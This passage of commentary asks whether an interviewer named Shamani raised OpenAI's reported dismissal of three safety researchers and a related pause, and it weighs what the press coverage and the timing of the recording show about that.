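The other event was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which it announced on 9 October. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, while they disputed its account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Shamani could have asked, without taking a side, how OpenAI's remaining safety staff can raise an alarm,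 or what an outsider could inspect to determine which account is right.

Neither TechRadar's opening account of the interview nor the headlines in the Indian press mention either event. That is weak evidence about what Shamani asked, because reporters choose a few minutes from a long conversation and a careful non-answer about staff rarely makes a headline. If the two men recorded the interview before 9 October, Shamani couldn't have asked about the announcement, and he could have raised the pause only if OpenAI had already made it public. If they recorded it in late October, Shamani's research brief should have included at least the dismissals.
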